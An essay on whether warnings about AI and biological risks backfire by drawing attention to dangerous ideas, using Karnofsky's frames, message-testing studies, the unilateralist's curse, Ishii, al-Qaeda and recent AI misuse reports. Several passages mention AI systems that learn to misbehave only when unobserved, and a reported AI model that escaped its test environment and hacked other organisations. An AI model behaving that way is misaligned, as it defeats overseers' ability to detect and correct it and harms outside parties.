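Karnofsky set out the caution frame and the competition frame in his 2021 essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* The caution frame warns that, if AI is developed in haste, an AI with dangerous goals might defeat humanity, or people might race to seize power and make their own values permanent. Someone who thinks this way might try to build trust between the major powers and discourage investment in AI research. The competition frame focuses on who builds AI first. It can lead someone to support a laboratory whose leaders they trust, or to favour a more adversarial foreign policy. Each side may see the other's most important work as harmful. Karnofsky was drawn to both frames, but feared that the competition frame would be "overrated by default".

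He was most worried about people in and around governments, especially in national security. He thought they cared a great deal about staying ahead of other countries and comparatively little about dangers that threaten every country, such as pandemics. He also wrote that he had seen his story play out in several significant cases but shouldn't give specifics, so nobody else can check whether those listeners had misunderstood the warning or would have raced anyway.

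A better explanation can help a listener who has missed half the argument, but not one who already accepts the danger and expects his rivals to continue anyway.

Karnofsky rejected the view that raising awareness had done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI. He thought that without those efforts the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have known about the risks or been working on them, which seemed worse on balance. He did not estimate how much the warnings had shortened that time. Critics such as Landau-Taylor count the founding of Anthropic among the harms of outreach, so Karnofsky also had a personal connection to the question. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company,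 and he has since gone to work there himself.

### Which messages to spread

Karnofsky thought it risky to tell people that powerful AI is important and may come soon without telling them much else. He had similar doubts about warnings that don't explain how AI is dangerous, or that stress the risks that are easiest to understand. "Dangerous" tends to imply "powerful", so a vague warning can have the same effect as telling people how powerful AI is. People who understand the danger poorly may also relax too early. If they have heard only that chatbots give harmful advice, they may decide that the problem is solved once companies improve the chatbots.

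Karnofsky put first the message that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could harm its makers too. This gives builders a reason to slow down. He wanted speakers to explain how this could happen, because otherwise the idea sounds like science fiction.

He also wanted people to understand that evidence of safety can mislead. He compared the problem to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who looked unusually clean during a crackdown on drugs because he was so good at hiding his drug use. Developers might respond to alarming incidents by training their systems to behave better, and the incidents might become rarer because the systems had learned to misbehave only when nobody would catch them. The public would then stop worrying even though the systems still misbehaved.

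His other messages were mostly about conduct, for example that developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it, and that companies may need to act in ways that would look odd in an ordinary business.

He preferred repeated conversations with people one knows to a viral post, and he wanted listeners to be able to defend the position in a detailed argument. He had taken precautions with his own series arguing that this could be humanity's most important century. The title referred to a century because he expected that timescale to be less exciting to the people who worried him most. He discussed misaligned AI before how soon powerful AI might come, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them. He wasn't sure he had got the balance right.

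One reader complained that the 2023 essay depended on five or ten other posts, many of which pointed to still more. Although the complaint was about the writing, it also shows a difficulty with the advice, since a friend may do that much reading over a few months but a minister with twenty minutes almost certainly won't.

### The fear of succeeding too soon

Later in 2023, after leading scientists and company heads had signed public warnings about extinction, another writer in the field worried that outreach had succeeded too much and too soon. The writer guessed that AI capable of causing extinction was 15 to 40 years away, and imagined reaching 2028 without a catastrophe. People would be enjoying AI's benefits and living with some of the harms that its other critics had predicted, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. The leaders who had spoken up would then be harder to persuade again,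 just as the real danger was starting.

The writer recommended saying plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and not treating the debate as won. The writer also suggested working with people concerned about AI's present harms on measures both groups want, such as outside evaluation of AI systems and legal liability.

A commenter replied that even if the most dangerous systems were decades away, AI would be impressive enough in ten years that few people would think the warnings had been false alarms. The writer accepted that this was at least plausible. Someone else thought that years of useful and apparently harmless products would make people dismiss the risk. Events have so far supported the first commenter's view. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model was reported to have escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, and such news does not make the warnings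 given in 2023 look foolish.

### Everyday harms or extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the November 2025 paper that tested messages on 1,063 Americans, argues that campaigns should start with harms people already recognise. It gives psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and people engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. The paper acknowledges that these reasons are inferred from research on other subjects, with no experiments on AI to support them.

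For their own test, the researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. This method ranks messages well but does not show how persuasive each one is, so a message could come last and still persuade many people.

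In the detailed results, extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary puts it last in every demographic group. Messages about jobs did best overall, but people in focus groups rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

This advice conflicts with Karnofsky's, since he warned against stressing the risks that are easiest to understand and the paper recommends stressing them for that reason. Part of the disagreement comes from their different audiences. The paper aims to mobilise voters, while Karnofsky was worried about people who might found an AI company, which a parent angry about what a chatbot said to a child is unlikely to do.

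The two do warn of the same failure, though. The paper concedes that a campaign about everyday harms may end with age limits on chatbots, which would calm the public without addressing the larger danger. It suggests that campaigners could direct the anger towards broader measures that would also help against catastrophes, such as testing before release, independent audits and liability. But an AI might behave well only while someone is watching, and voters who have never heard this have no reason to insist on tests that account for it.

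A campaign could try to cover both by starting with familiar harms and then moving on to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes testing this approach in focus groups of American liberals and conservatives. The July script moved from present problems to future catastrophe and cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The August script replaced those warnings with an account of the OpenAI model's escape and its attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

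The Engagious result is promising but rough. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. In the first round, people supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for only those rules may not need to frighten people.

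Some conservative men in the groups brought up competition with China themselves, objecting that if the United States regulated its companies, nothing would restrain China. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement. National polls are similarly mixed. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the country to lead in AI, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports wide support for that aim among 2,000 Americans. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

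These answers are consistent, because people can want to win and still refuse to give up safety for it. But the answers depend on the options a pollster offers. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of voters supported a ban on local data centres, but only 38% did when the question offered safety standards as an alternative. A politician who wants a race is unlikely to phrase the question as Change Research did.

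### When any one group can publish

People who are careful about what they say publicly cannot stop others from being careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is a problem even when everyone means well. Suppose several groups know the same dangerous fact, and each would publish it only if it believed that would do more good than harm. If publication would do harm, most groups may see this and keep quiet, but a single group that overestimates the benefits can still release the fact. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic group.

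The hydrogen bomb is one example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

Let *N* be the number of groups, and *p* the chance that any one of them wrongly judges publication to be worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

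1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If five groups each have a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten such groups it is 65%, even though each group's chance of error is still 10%.

The more harmful publication would be, the lower *p* is, because groups are less likely to misjudge a disastrous disclosure than a slightly harmful one. The chance of publication also depends on whether the groups judge independently. Groups in a small field read the same essays and often depend on the same donors, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same judgement, the chance of publication would stay at 10%, but no group would dissent and catch the error.

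Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three remedies. The groups can share their evidence and try to agree, though this may itself spread the dangerous information. A group can also demand stronger evidence before acting, by asking what it would mean if every other group had decided against publication. In their model, if only one group is able to act, it should go ahead whenever it estimates the benefit to be above zero. With one other group able to act, the threshold rises to 0.54 on a scale where a typical error is 1, and with three others it rises to 1. Finally, the groups can follow a rule or a majority vote while keeping their own opinions or, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought".

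Scientists have sometimes done this. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

Bostrom and his colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour such restraint. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and his colleagues, however, suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know.

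The unilateralist's curse applies best to an unpublished method for causing harm, because nobody can take it back once it is published. It applies less well to general warnings about AI, because thousands of people have already given them and one more article makes very little difference. Those warnings also affect the public, who would have no say if only the organisations that might publish could vote.

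### Rules for speakers

People who work on preventing pandemics have tried to make such reasoning a habit. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) worry that well-meaning discussion groups could end up doing most of the world's brainstorming about catastrophic biological attacks. Their *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* advises people who take or run BlueDot Impact's introductory biosecurity course.

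They ask participants not to invent new ways of causing harm, to use well-known historical examples, and to focus on defences that work against many threats, such as cleaner indoor air. Before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon about catastrophic biological risks, participants should consult others, preferably senior people in the field. Groups should agree at the start that anyone may interrupt a conversation that is becoming dangerous. Sometimes it is better to change the subject without saying why, because an open objection can draw attention to the worrying idea.

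The guidance also lists subjects that seem safe, so that beginners aren't too afraid to talk at all. A group may imagine a virus with a 99% fatality rate that spreads like measles, as long as nobody speculates about the biology. It may discuss published tests of how well chatbots explain familiar biological weapons, but should be warier of discussing whether chatbots could devise new ones.

To show how much harm early publication might do, Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over 30 years and would become widely known in ten years anyway. Publishing it now lengthens the world's exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but that is true only if the design itself has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it instead accounts for 5% of a total risk of, say,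 10%, publication raises the total to 10.25%. Even that increase could be far too large to justify a blog post.

People who speak about AI can borrow several of these rules. They can leave out methods, brief officials privately about a specific weakness, and agree with colleagues beforehand on what not to say. They can also disclose a problem first to the few people able to fix it and later to everyone else. Staged disclosure works best when a fix is possible. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that programmers can usually patch a flaw in software, while biological weaknesses are often vastly harder to repair. If the general idea that AI will be powerful is what might set off a race, the people told first would have nothing to fix.

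Being vivid can conflict with being discreet. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post about a test of different stories, reports that the most compelling one had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The post sensibly recommends examples that readers can picture, but a story like that could be an attention hazard even if it includes no chemistry.

### What happens to a carefully chosen message

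Speakers rarely keep control of the wording. The best-known warning of 2023 was a "twenty-two-word statement" (CJR) about the risk of extinction from AI. It was too short to explain why the people building AI would be among the victims, but a longer one might not have attracted as many signatures or headlines. *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'* (Olson, 2023) describes a worse case from about the same time. An Air Force colonel told a conference about a drone that attacked its own operator. He had mistakenly presented a thought experiment as fact, and several news outlets reported the attack as real. Karnofsky would probably have approved of the message that AI can harm the people using it, but it reached the public as a false report.

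Private persuasion avoids headlines, but it can look like concealment if outsiders find out. *The Progressive* published the bomb's mechanism partly because its staff objected to a security elite making nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Secrecy helped create the group that broke it, and an agreement among AI organisations to keep the public out could have the same effect. Wilson objects for another reason, claiming that the great shifts in how societies respond to existential risks came from changes in public feeling rather than quiet conversations among experts. The pause on recombinant DNA research is at least a partial exception, though it needed the consent of a few scientists rather than companies with billions of dollars at stake.

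Researchers know little about whether better wording changes what people later do. Studies of messages mostly record what people say straight after hearing them. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the share who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. That rise does not show whether anyone wrote to a legislator or went to work for an AI company. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends that future research measure behaviour, such as donations and membership of campaign groups.

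None of these studies set out to recruit founders, investors or defence officials, the listeners who matter most to Karnofsky's argument. A researcher could learn more by randomly assigning legislators' offices to a briefing on AI's power or a briefing on the danger to its builders, then tracking which bills they support over the next year or two.

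## Whether warnings led states and terrorists to biological weapons

People who say that warnings can backfire often cite two cases from the history of biological weapons. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says that Japan learned from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using biological weapons, that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Neither warning gave away a technical secret, so if both claims are true, they support Bostrom's argument that a defender's fears can shorten an attacker's search. The evidence for the claim about al-Qaeda is much better than the evidence for the claim about Japan.

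### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, built up Japan's biological weapons programme from the early 1930s. According to the usual account, he heard about the Geneva Protocol and reasoned that governments would not bother to ban a weapon that didn't work.

Lewis and colleagues cite Carus, a specialist on biological weapons, for their version. Tsuneishi, a leading Japanese historian of the programme, is more careful. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005), he writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii, and he gives no source. Neither account quotes a letter or speech in which Ishii gave this reason. Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, explains the programme's origins at length without naming the Protocol as a cause.

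Better evidence may no longer exist. The Japanese authorities destroyed research sites and military documents after the surrender, and the Americans gave Ishii's scientists immunity from prosecution in exchange for their findings.

The dates fit the story. Governments signed the Protocol in June 1925, and by 1926, according to Harris, Ishii believed biological warfare was the weapon of the future. But he was finishing a doctorate in microbiology that year, and an army microbiologist could well have had the idea unprompted. He could also have got it from earlier diplomacy. Zanders recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the League of Nations, with Japan as a permanent member of its Council, had been discussing poison gas since 1920 and finished a report on future chemical and bacteriological threats in 1924.

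Harris also gives many reasons why Ishii would have pressed on. He was an ultranationalist who belonged to several of the secret societies then influencing the army, and he hoped that biological weapons would advance both Japan and his own career. His patrons included a former army surgeon general, a war minister, and a general who got him out of legal trouble. Tsuneishi says Ishii also spent two years visiting research facilities in America and Europe before he set up his main laboratory in Tokyo in 1932. That year Japan completed its seizure of Manchuria, where army commanders gave him men, money and a place to experiment on prisoners in secret.

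Ishii very probably heard of the Protocol, though these accounts don't show how or when, and it probably didn't change what he did. It might have drawn his attention to germs when he was a young doctor, and Harris describes him as the key organiser of the whole programme, so influencing him alone could have mattered a great deal. But seven years passed between the signing and the Tokyo laboratory. If an expansionist army had not gained power and territory in that time, Ishii might have remained a professor running small secret experiments.

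Comparing the Protocol with saying nothing is even harder, because a treaty does more than warn. The Protocol banned the use of biological weapons but let governments make and store them, and many governments declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it. A suspicious general could conclude that his rivals meant to keep such weapons in reserve, whether or not the weapons were effective. But the Protocol also laid the foundations for later treaties that banned possession, and in 1987 it gave the United Nations a legal basis for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons.

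If the Protocol did inspire Ishii, it contributed to an atrocity. His network employed more than 10,000 people by the end of 1939. Tsuneishi documents 850 deaths from its experiments up to July 1943, and specialists widely accept that 3,000 people had died at the main site by the end of the war. Harris estimates that the crimes of Japan's medical researchers as a whole caused several hundred thousand deaths.

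The weapons nevertheless disappointed the army. A 1940 attack on the city of Ningbo killed 106 people, which Tsuneishi considers a military failure given the risks to the bombers. In a 1942 campaign the weapons caused more than 10,000 casualties, all of them Japanese soldiers, of whom over 1,700 died. Ishii had already admitted to his superior in 1941 that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". If he had taken the ban as proof that the weapon worked, he was mistaken, because governments also ban weapons for being cruel. The officers who advised the League in 1920 had called gas fundamentally cruel without claiming that it won battles.

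### Zawahiri's message

Unlike the Japanese case, the al-Qaeda case includes a private message from one of the people who made the decision. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought a desktop computer and a laptop in Kabul for $1,100, according to ArtsJournal (2004). Someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. The desktop held nearly a thousand text documents, and its main user had been Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, say instead that the seller traced the machines to the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. A looter's account of where his goods came from is weak evidence, but the *Journal* said American officials had confirmed the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

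On 15 April 1999 Zawahiri wrote to Atif that al-Qaeda had become aware of "these weapons" only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make. He also reminded Atif that they had already discussed hiring a specialist as the quickest and cheapest way to proceed. The two men had therefore been considering the project before he wrote, but the message does not record when they first thought of it.

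It is also unclear which weapons he meant. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, Leitenberg (2005) takes the phrase to mean biological weapons. The journalist Peter Bergen, in a passage reproduced by 911plus, takes it to include chemical weapons too.

Zawahiri did not name the people whose concern had alerted him. Leitenberg thinks he meant William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who in November 1997 held up a bag of sugar on national television and said that the same amount of a germ weapon could kill half the population of Washington. Pita and Gunaratna call this only a possibility, though they mention an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the bag later turned up in Afghanistan. Journalists had been giving similar warnings. When asked in WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) who the enemy was, the television producer Peter Klein named himself and every other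 reporter who covered bioterrorism.

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted weapons of mass destruction in any case. The organisation's formal structure, which dated from the early 1990s, included a committee for them, and in 1998 bin Laden declared acquiring them a religious duty. *Al Qaeda Documents Outline Serious Weapons Program* (Boettcher and Arnesen, 2002) reports a heavy emphasis on building a nuclear device, based on documents from a house in Kabul. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, believed that the group became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

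None of this contradicts Zawahiri's account. A group can want to kill on a huge scale for years without settling on a means, and he was describing how his group came to notice one. Tenet's explanation also overlaps with his, because the 1995 discovery that Aum Shinrikyo had been working on germs was one reason American officials began to talk about them so much. A newspaper reader in Afghanistan could have learned of the attack and the American alarm in the same week.

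Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote that the group had heard the warning. This is the strongest evidence in either case that a warning was heard, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had nothing to gain by crediting American officials. The warning probably also influenced what al-Qaeda did, by directing an existing ambition towards a particular weapon or by bringing the work forward. His account calls for some caution, because he was arguing for a project and had reason to stress how easy it would be and how long al-Qaeda had neglected it.

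### How far al-Qaeda got

Zawahiri and Atif started the programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first efforts apparently aimed at a chemical weapon, and after several months Zawahiri dismissed them as "wasted effort and money".

Zawahiri had more hope of the specialist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who travelled to Europe in 1999 to look for material and contacts. Ahmed reported in his letters that he could not get what he wanted and needed more money. According to Leitenberg, he was also unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree in science who spent several months in 2001 at a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion that autumn forced al-Qaeda to abandon the site, and the Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December.

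Investigators disagree about how much he had achieved. Leitenberg concludes that al-Qaeda never obtained a usable pathogen and had apparently not begun laboratory work when it lost the site. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission, judged that the programme was more advanced than intelligence analysts had believed before the war, although al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties. The Commission also mentioned reports of greater laboratory progress, but said questions remained about their reliability. A Commission member told Leitenberg that people should treat this intelligence as sceptically as the earlier claims about Iraq.

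Whether or not the warnings inspired al-Qaeda's programme, it produced no attack. If they did inspire it, the result was that al-Qaeda spent some money and a few people's time, and nobody died as far as the public record shows. That doesn't make the warnings harmless, because the work stopped when the US-led coalition invaded Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks. With several more years and a better scientist, al-Qaeda might have succeeded.

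### Leitenberg's case against the official warnings

Leitenberg, an expert on arms control, argues that between 1995 and 2001 officials and their advisers greatly exaggerated how easily terrorists could make biological weapons, though he does not think officials should have kept quiet about the weapons. They repeatedly said that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. Officials routinely credited small groups with abilities that only large state programmes had possessed. In one series of government exercises, the imaginary terrorists had "obtained a sample" of plague, with no explanation of how they grew or spread it.

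He contrasts this with a modest historical record. Five databases compiled in the 1990s, which together cover nearly the whole twentieth century, contain very few real biological or chemical attacks and a great many hoaxes. One of them lists only one death from such terrorism in the United States in a hundred years. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and technical equipment but failed to make biological weapons in four years of trying.

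He argues that exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in these weapons, and gives al-Qaeda as his example. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Most of it is a single message from Zawahiri, which does not show how much of al-Qaeda's interest came from American talk and how much from Aum Shinrikyo's attack.

The message does suggest that exaggerating how easy the weapons were to make encouraged al-Qaeda. By Zawahiri's account, the group noticed its enemies saying that they were simple to make, but he discovered within months that they were not. Because the claim was largely false, it was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. An official who described the danger accurately, including the many ways well-funded groups had failed, would have encouraged him less.

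Some of the people Leitenberg criticises admitted exaggerating, but said that governments would not pay for defences otherwise. Gerald Epstein made a better argument to Congress in February 2005. He said that defences take years to build, and that biotechnology was spreading so fast that terrorists' skills at the time mattered less than the skills terrorists would have later. Leitenberg answered that Epstein's word "inevitably" covers a longer time than "several years".

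After the warnings, and the anthrax letters that killed Americans in late 2001, the US government appropriated nearly $30 billion for biodefence within about four years, with almost no analysis of the threat. It is unclear how much safety the money bought. During part of the same period, the Defense Department sold surplus laboratory equipment at about a tenth of its original cost, and some of it reached dealers who resold it abroad. The warnings may also have misdirected defenders. The director of the World Trade Center reported that security advisers had told him to expect a chemical or biological attack, so he bought protective suits and training for his staff.

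In al-Qaeda's case, it is unclear whether the warnings were better or worse than silence would have been. They helped to start a programme that failed, and they led to funding for defences that nobody has had to use against a major terrorist attack. Calm, accurate warnings would probably have been better than either alarm or silence, because they could have justified sensible precautions without making biological weapons sound like an easy option.

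### A few experts or many amateurs

The danger of publicity depends partly on who the adversaries are. Lewis and colleagues distinguish between a world with a few highly sophisticated adversaries and one with many unsophisticated ones. A capable state will already know an obvious idea, or will soon think of it, so publishing the idea mainly helps defenders. Less capable people might never think of it on their own, and publicity removes that obstacle for many of them.

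The formula used earlier, (1 − *p*) × *q*, shows the difference. Suppose there are ten hostile states, each with a 95% chance of noticing some idea unaided, and a campaign would alert half of those that had not noticed it. The campaign then alerts 0.25 states on average. Now suppose there are 1,000 violent groups, each with a 5% chance of noticing the idea unaided, and the campaign would alert a tenth of the rest. It then alerts 95 groups on average.

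We can't tell which is worse from the numbers alone, because most of those groups could do nothing with the idea. Among the 95 groups, we would expect about 0.1 capable attackers if one in a thousand could turn the idea into a weapon, and nearly two if one in fifty could. Publicity about an idea therefore becomes more dangerous as the other obstacles fall, which is why it matters whether AI can help amateurs with biological work.

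Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and suggest that the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous to publish. By that standard, a general warning reveals little that is dangerous. Al-Qaeda had the idea by the spring of 1999 but failed over the next two and a half years to find enough money, expertise and material. Whoever sent the 2001 letters did have the skills. Leitenberg reports that the prevailing assumption in 2005 was that the sender came from inside the American biodefence programme, and such a person would not have needed a politician's televised warning to get the idea.

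Neither of the famous cases fits the two types neatly. Ishii worked for a state and had expert training, so by that distinction he would have found the idea without the Protocol. Al-Qaeda had educated leaders, including Zawahiri, a doctor, yet by his account they overlooked these weapons until their enemies mentioned them. Officials may be wrong to assume that a clever opponent has already thought of everything.

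### When secrecy gets in the way of defence

The belief that openness can protect people is older than the Geneva Protocol. In 1921 the British statesman Lord Robert Cecil asked the League of Nations to appeal to scientists to publish all their research on war gases. He argued that if every country had the same knowledge, nobody would find the weapons practical to use. Governments did not fairly test this idea, but more recent events show how secrecy can hinder the people responsible for responding to a threat.

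In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin, a poison produced by bacteria, and reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Researchers normally deposit genetic sequences in a public database, but they asked the journal to let them withhold this one because a malicious reader might use it. The journal agreed because no treatment yet existed.

Lewis and colleagues think this well-meant decision may have increased the risk. Few other laboratories could work on a treatment without the sequence. When some eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original reports about how unusual the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked against it. Secrecy had also made it harder to find out whether a new treatment was needed.

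The researchers did what many careful speakers would advise, announcing the danger but withholding the details. As a result, the public heard an alarming claim that few experts could check. Nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone, and Lewis and colleagues say only that it would probably have slowed work on a treatment. They add that the worst plausible outcome was a new terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, so at least limited disclosure may have been better.

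Lewis and colleagues are more cautious about a 2001 paper in which Australian scientists described an unexpected result with a mouse virus. Some experts thought it should never have been published, because it might help someone modify a far more dangerous human virus. Others said it was useful because it prompted work on new drugs. The worst case threatened civilisation, so Lewis and colleagues conclude that the reasons for publishing had to be correspondingly stronger.

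### What the records leave out

The cases of Ishii and al-Qaeda are famous because the wrong people apparently noticed a warning. Suppose a government warns about a weapon and strengthens its defences. The warning inspires five groups to attempt an attack, but the defences persuade ten others to drop the idea, so there are five fewer attempts overall. Historians may later find the five programmes and a captured letter or two, but almost nothing about the other ten groups, because people seldom write down why they did not pursue a weapon.

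There is some evidence of such restraint. Yoram Schweitzer, an Israeli specialist on terrorism, listed four considerations that discourage terrorist groups from using biological weapons: their dependence on friendly states, the opinions of local supporters, the opinions of foreign supporters, and their own survival. His list does not include good defences, but a warning could strengthen some of the considerations on it, for instance by making a state less willing to shelter such a group.

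A fairer test would look at what followed each warning, and Leitenberg's survey allows a rough attempt. Besides al-Qaeda and the sender of the 2001 letters, he counts only two non-state groups as significant cases: a sect in Oregon that contaminated food in 1984, and Aum Shinrikyo, which began its work in 1990. Both acted before the wave of official warnings in the later 1990s. He thinks the clearest result of that publicity was a large number of hoaxes. Official American estimates of how many states had offensive programmes also fell by a quarter to a third from their peak of about 13 in mid-2001, during some of the greatest alarm, although better intelligence may explain part of the fall.

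These figures count against the idea that warnings regularly create new programmes, but they are too small to rule out an occasional one. The record also has gaps, because a group that got the idea from a warning would normally hide its work and might destroy its files. Cullison found Zawahiri's message by chance, on a computer he bought to replace his own.

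## Whether warnings about AI attract people who would do harm

Zawahiri wrote to a colleague that his enemies' warnings had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to a weapon. No comparable message has come to light from anyone who has misused AI. AI companies can see what suspicious customers ask their systems to do, and they publish reports about some of the accounts they close, but customers seldom explain what first made them think of using AI.

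### How spies, criminals and bombers came to use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign by hackers it called GTG-1002, and said with high confidence that they worked for the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in mainly to approve important decisions.

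The hackers had very likely heard that AI could help them, since experts had been predicting it for years. But Anthropic did not say how the hackers came to choose Claude, and they hardly needed a warning to choose it. They already broke into computers for a living, and by 2025 programmers all over the world were using tools like Claude Code. They relied on ordinary open-source security software for much of the rest of the operation, which suggests that they used whatever was useful.

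Ordinary criminals seem to have come to AI in much the same way. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, evidently for money. In October, OpenAI wrote that the attackers it had caught were adding AI to their old methods to work faster.

Some people planning violence have used chatbots too. Police in Las Vegas said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT questions beforehand. His notes, which police released, were about the state of the country and the comrades he had lost. After a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May, federal investigators said in a court filing that he had used an AI chat program for research. They attributed the attack to his nihilism and his belief that people should not have children. The authorities did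 not suggest in either case that a warning about AI had given the attacker the idea.

ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users by then, so the chance that such a man would notice it unaided (*p* in the earlier formula) was close to one. A campaign about AI risk could hardly have raised that chance.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only people who were caught and whom a company or prosecutor chose to describe. Researchers have also seldom asked what first interested attackers in AI. According to *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in West Point's terrorism journal, scholars of AI and terrorism have concentrated on how violent groups misuse AI, how that misuse may evolve, and how governments can use AI against them. Interviews with convicted offenders or search histories seized by police might show what first interested them in AI.

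For now, the simplest explanation is that people who misuse AI adopted a popular tool for things they already wanted to do. That is fairly reassuring about fraud and hacking, where the uses of AI are obvious, but less so about biology, where someone might use a chatbot for years without thinking to ask it for laboratory advice.

### Announcements of dangerous capabilities

AI companies now warn that their own models might help people do serious harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as "High" in biology, a level in its safety rules for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the system could do this. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.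 Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Health officials, companies that sell synthetic DNA and other AI companies learn from such a notice that they may need to prepare. Outside researchers can test its claim, and legislators can ask the company about it. Honest biologists also learn why the system has started refusing some of their questions.

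An attacker who reads the company's notice learns that the people who know the product best think it might help someone like him. This is very close to what Bostrom meant by an attention hazard, and to the encouragement that Zawahiri took from American officials. But the attacker also learns that the company is watching for requests like his. He may give up, or he may look for a system with weaker safeguards, in which case the notice has shifted the threat to another company.

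The wording of a warning affects whom it might encourage. Anthropic's statement was about attackers with ample resources, so it would give a lone amateur little encouragement. OpenAI's "High" rating was about novices, and newspapers are more likely to repeat the rating than the sentence about the lack of definitive evidence. As with the American warnings, a notice that leaves out the difficulties an attacker would still face could do more damage than one that describes them in general terms.

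Neither company appears to have published figures showing whether attempts at misuse rose after these notices. A rise would be hard to interpret anyway, because on the day OpenAI announced the rating, it also released a more capable product and strengthened its monitoring for biological misuse. Better monitoring detects more attempts even if the actual number stays the same, and a more capable product may attract misusers who never read safety notices.

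Researchers could partly address this problem by comparing requests about biological weapons with requests about an unrelated crime on the same system. They could also count attempts on a rival's system that did not change that week. The companies hold the data and could give independent researchers the totals without revealing what anyone asked.

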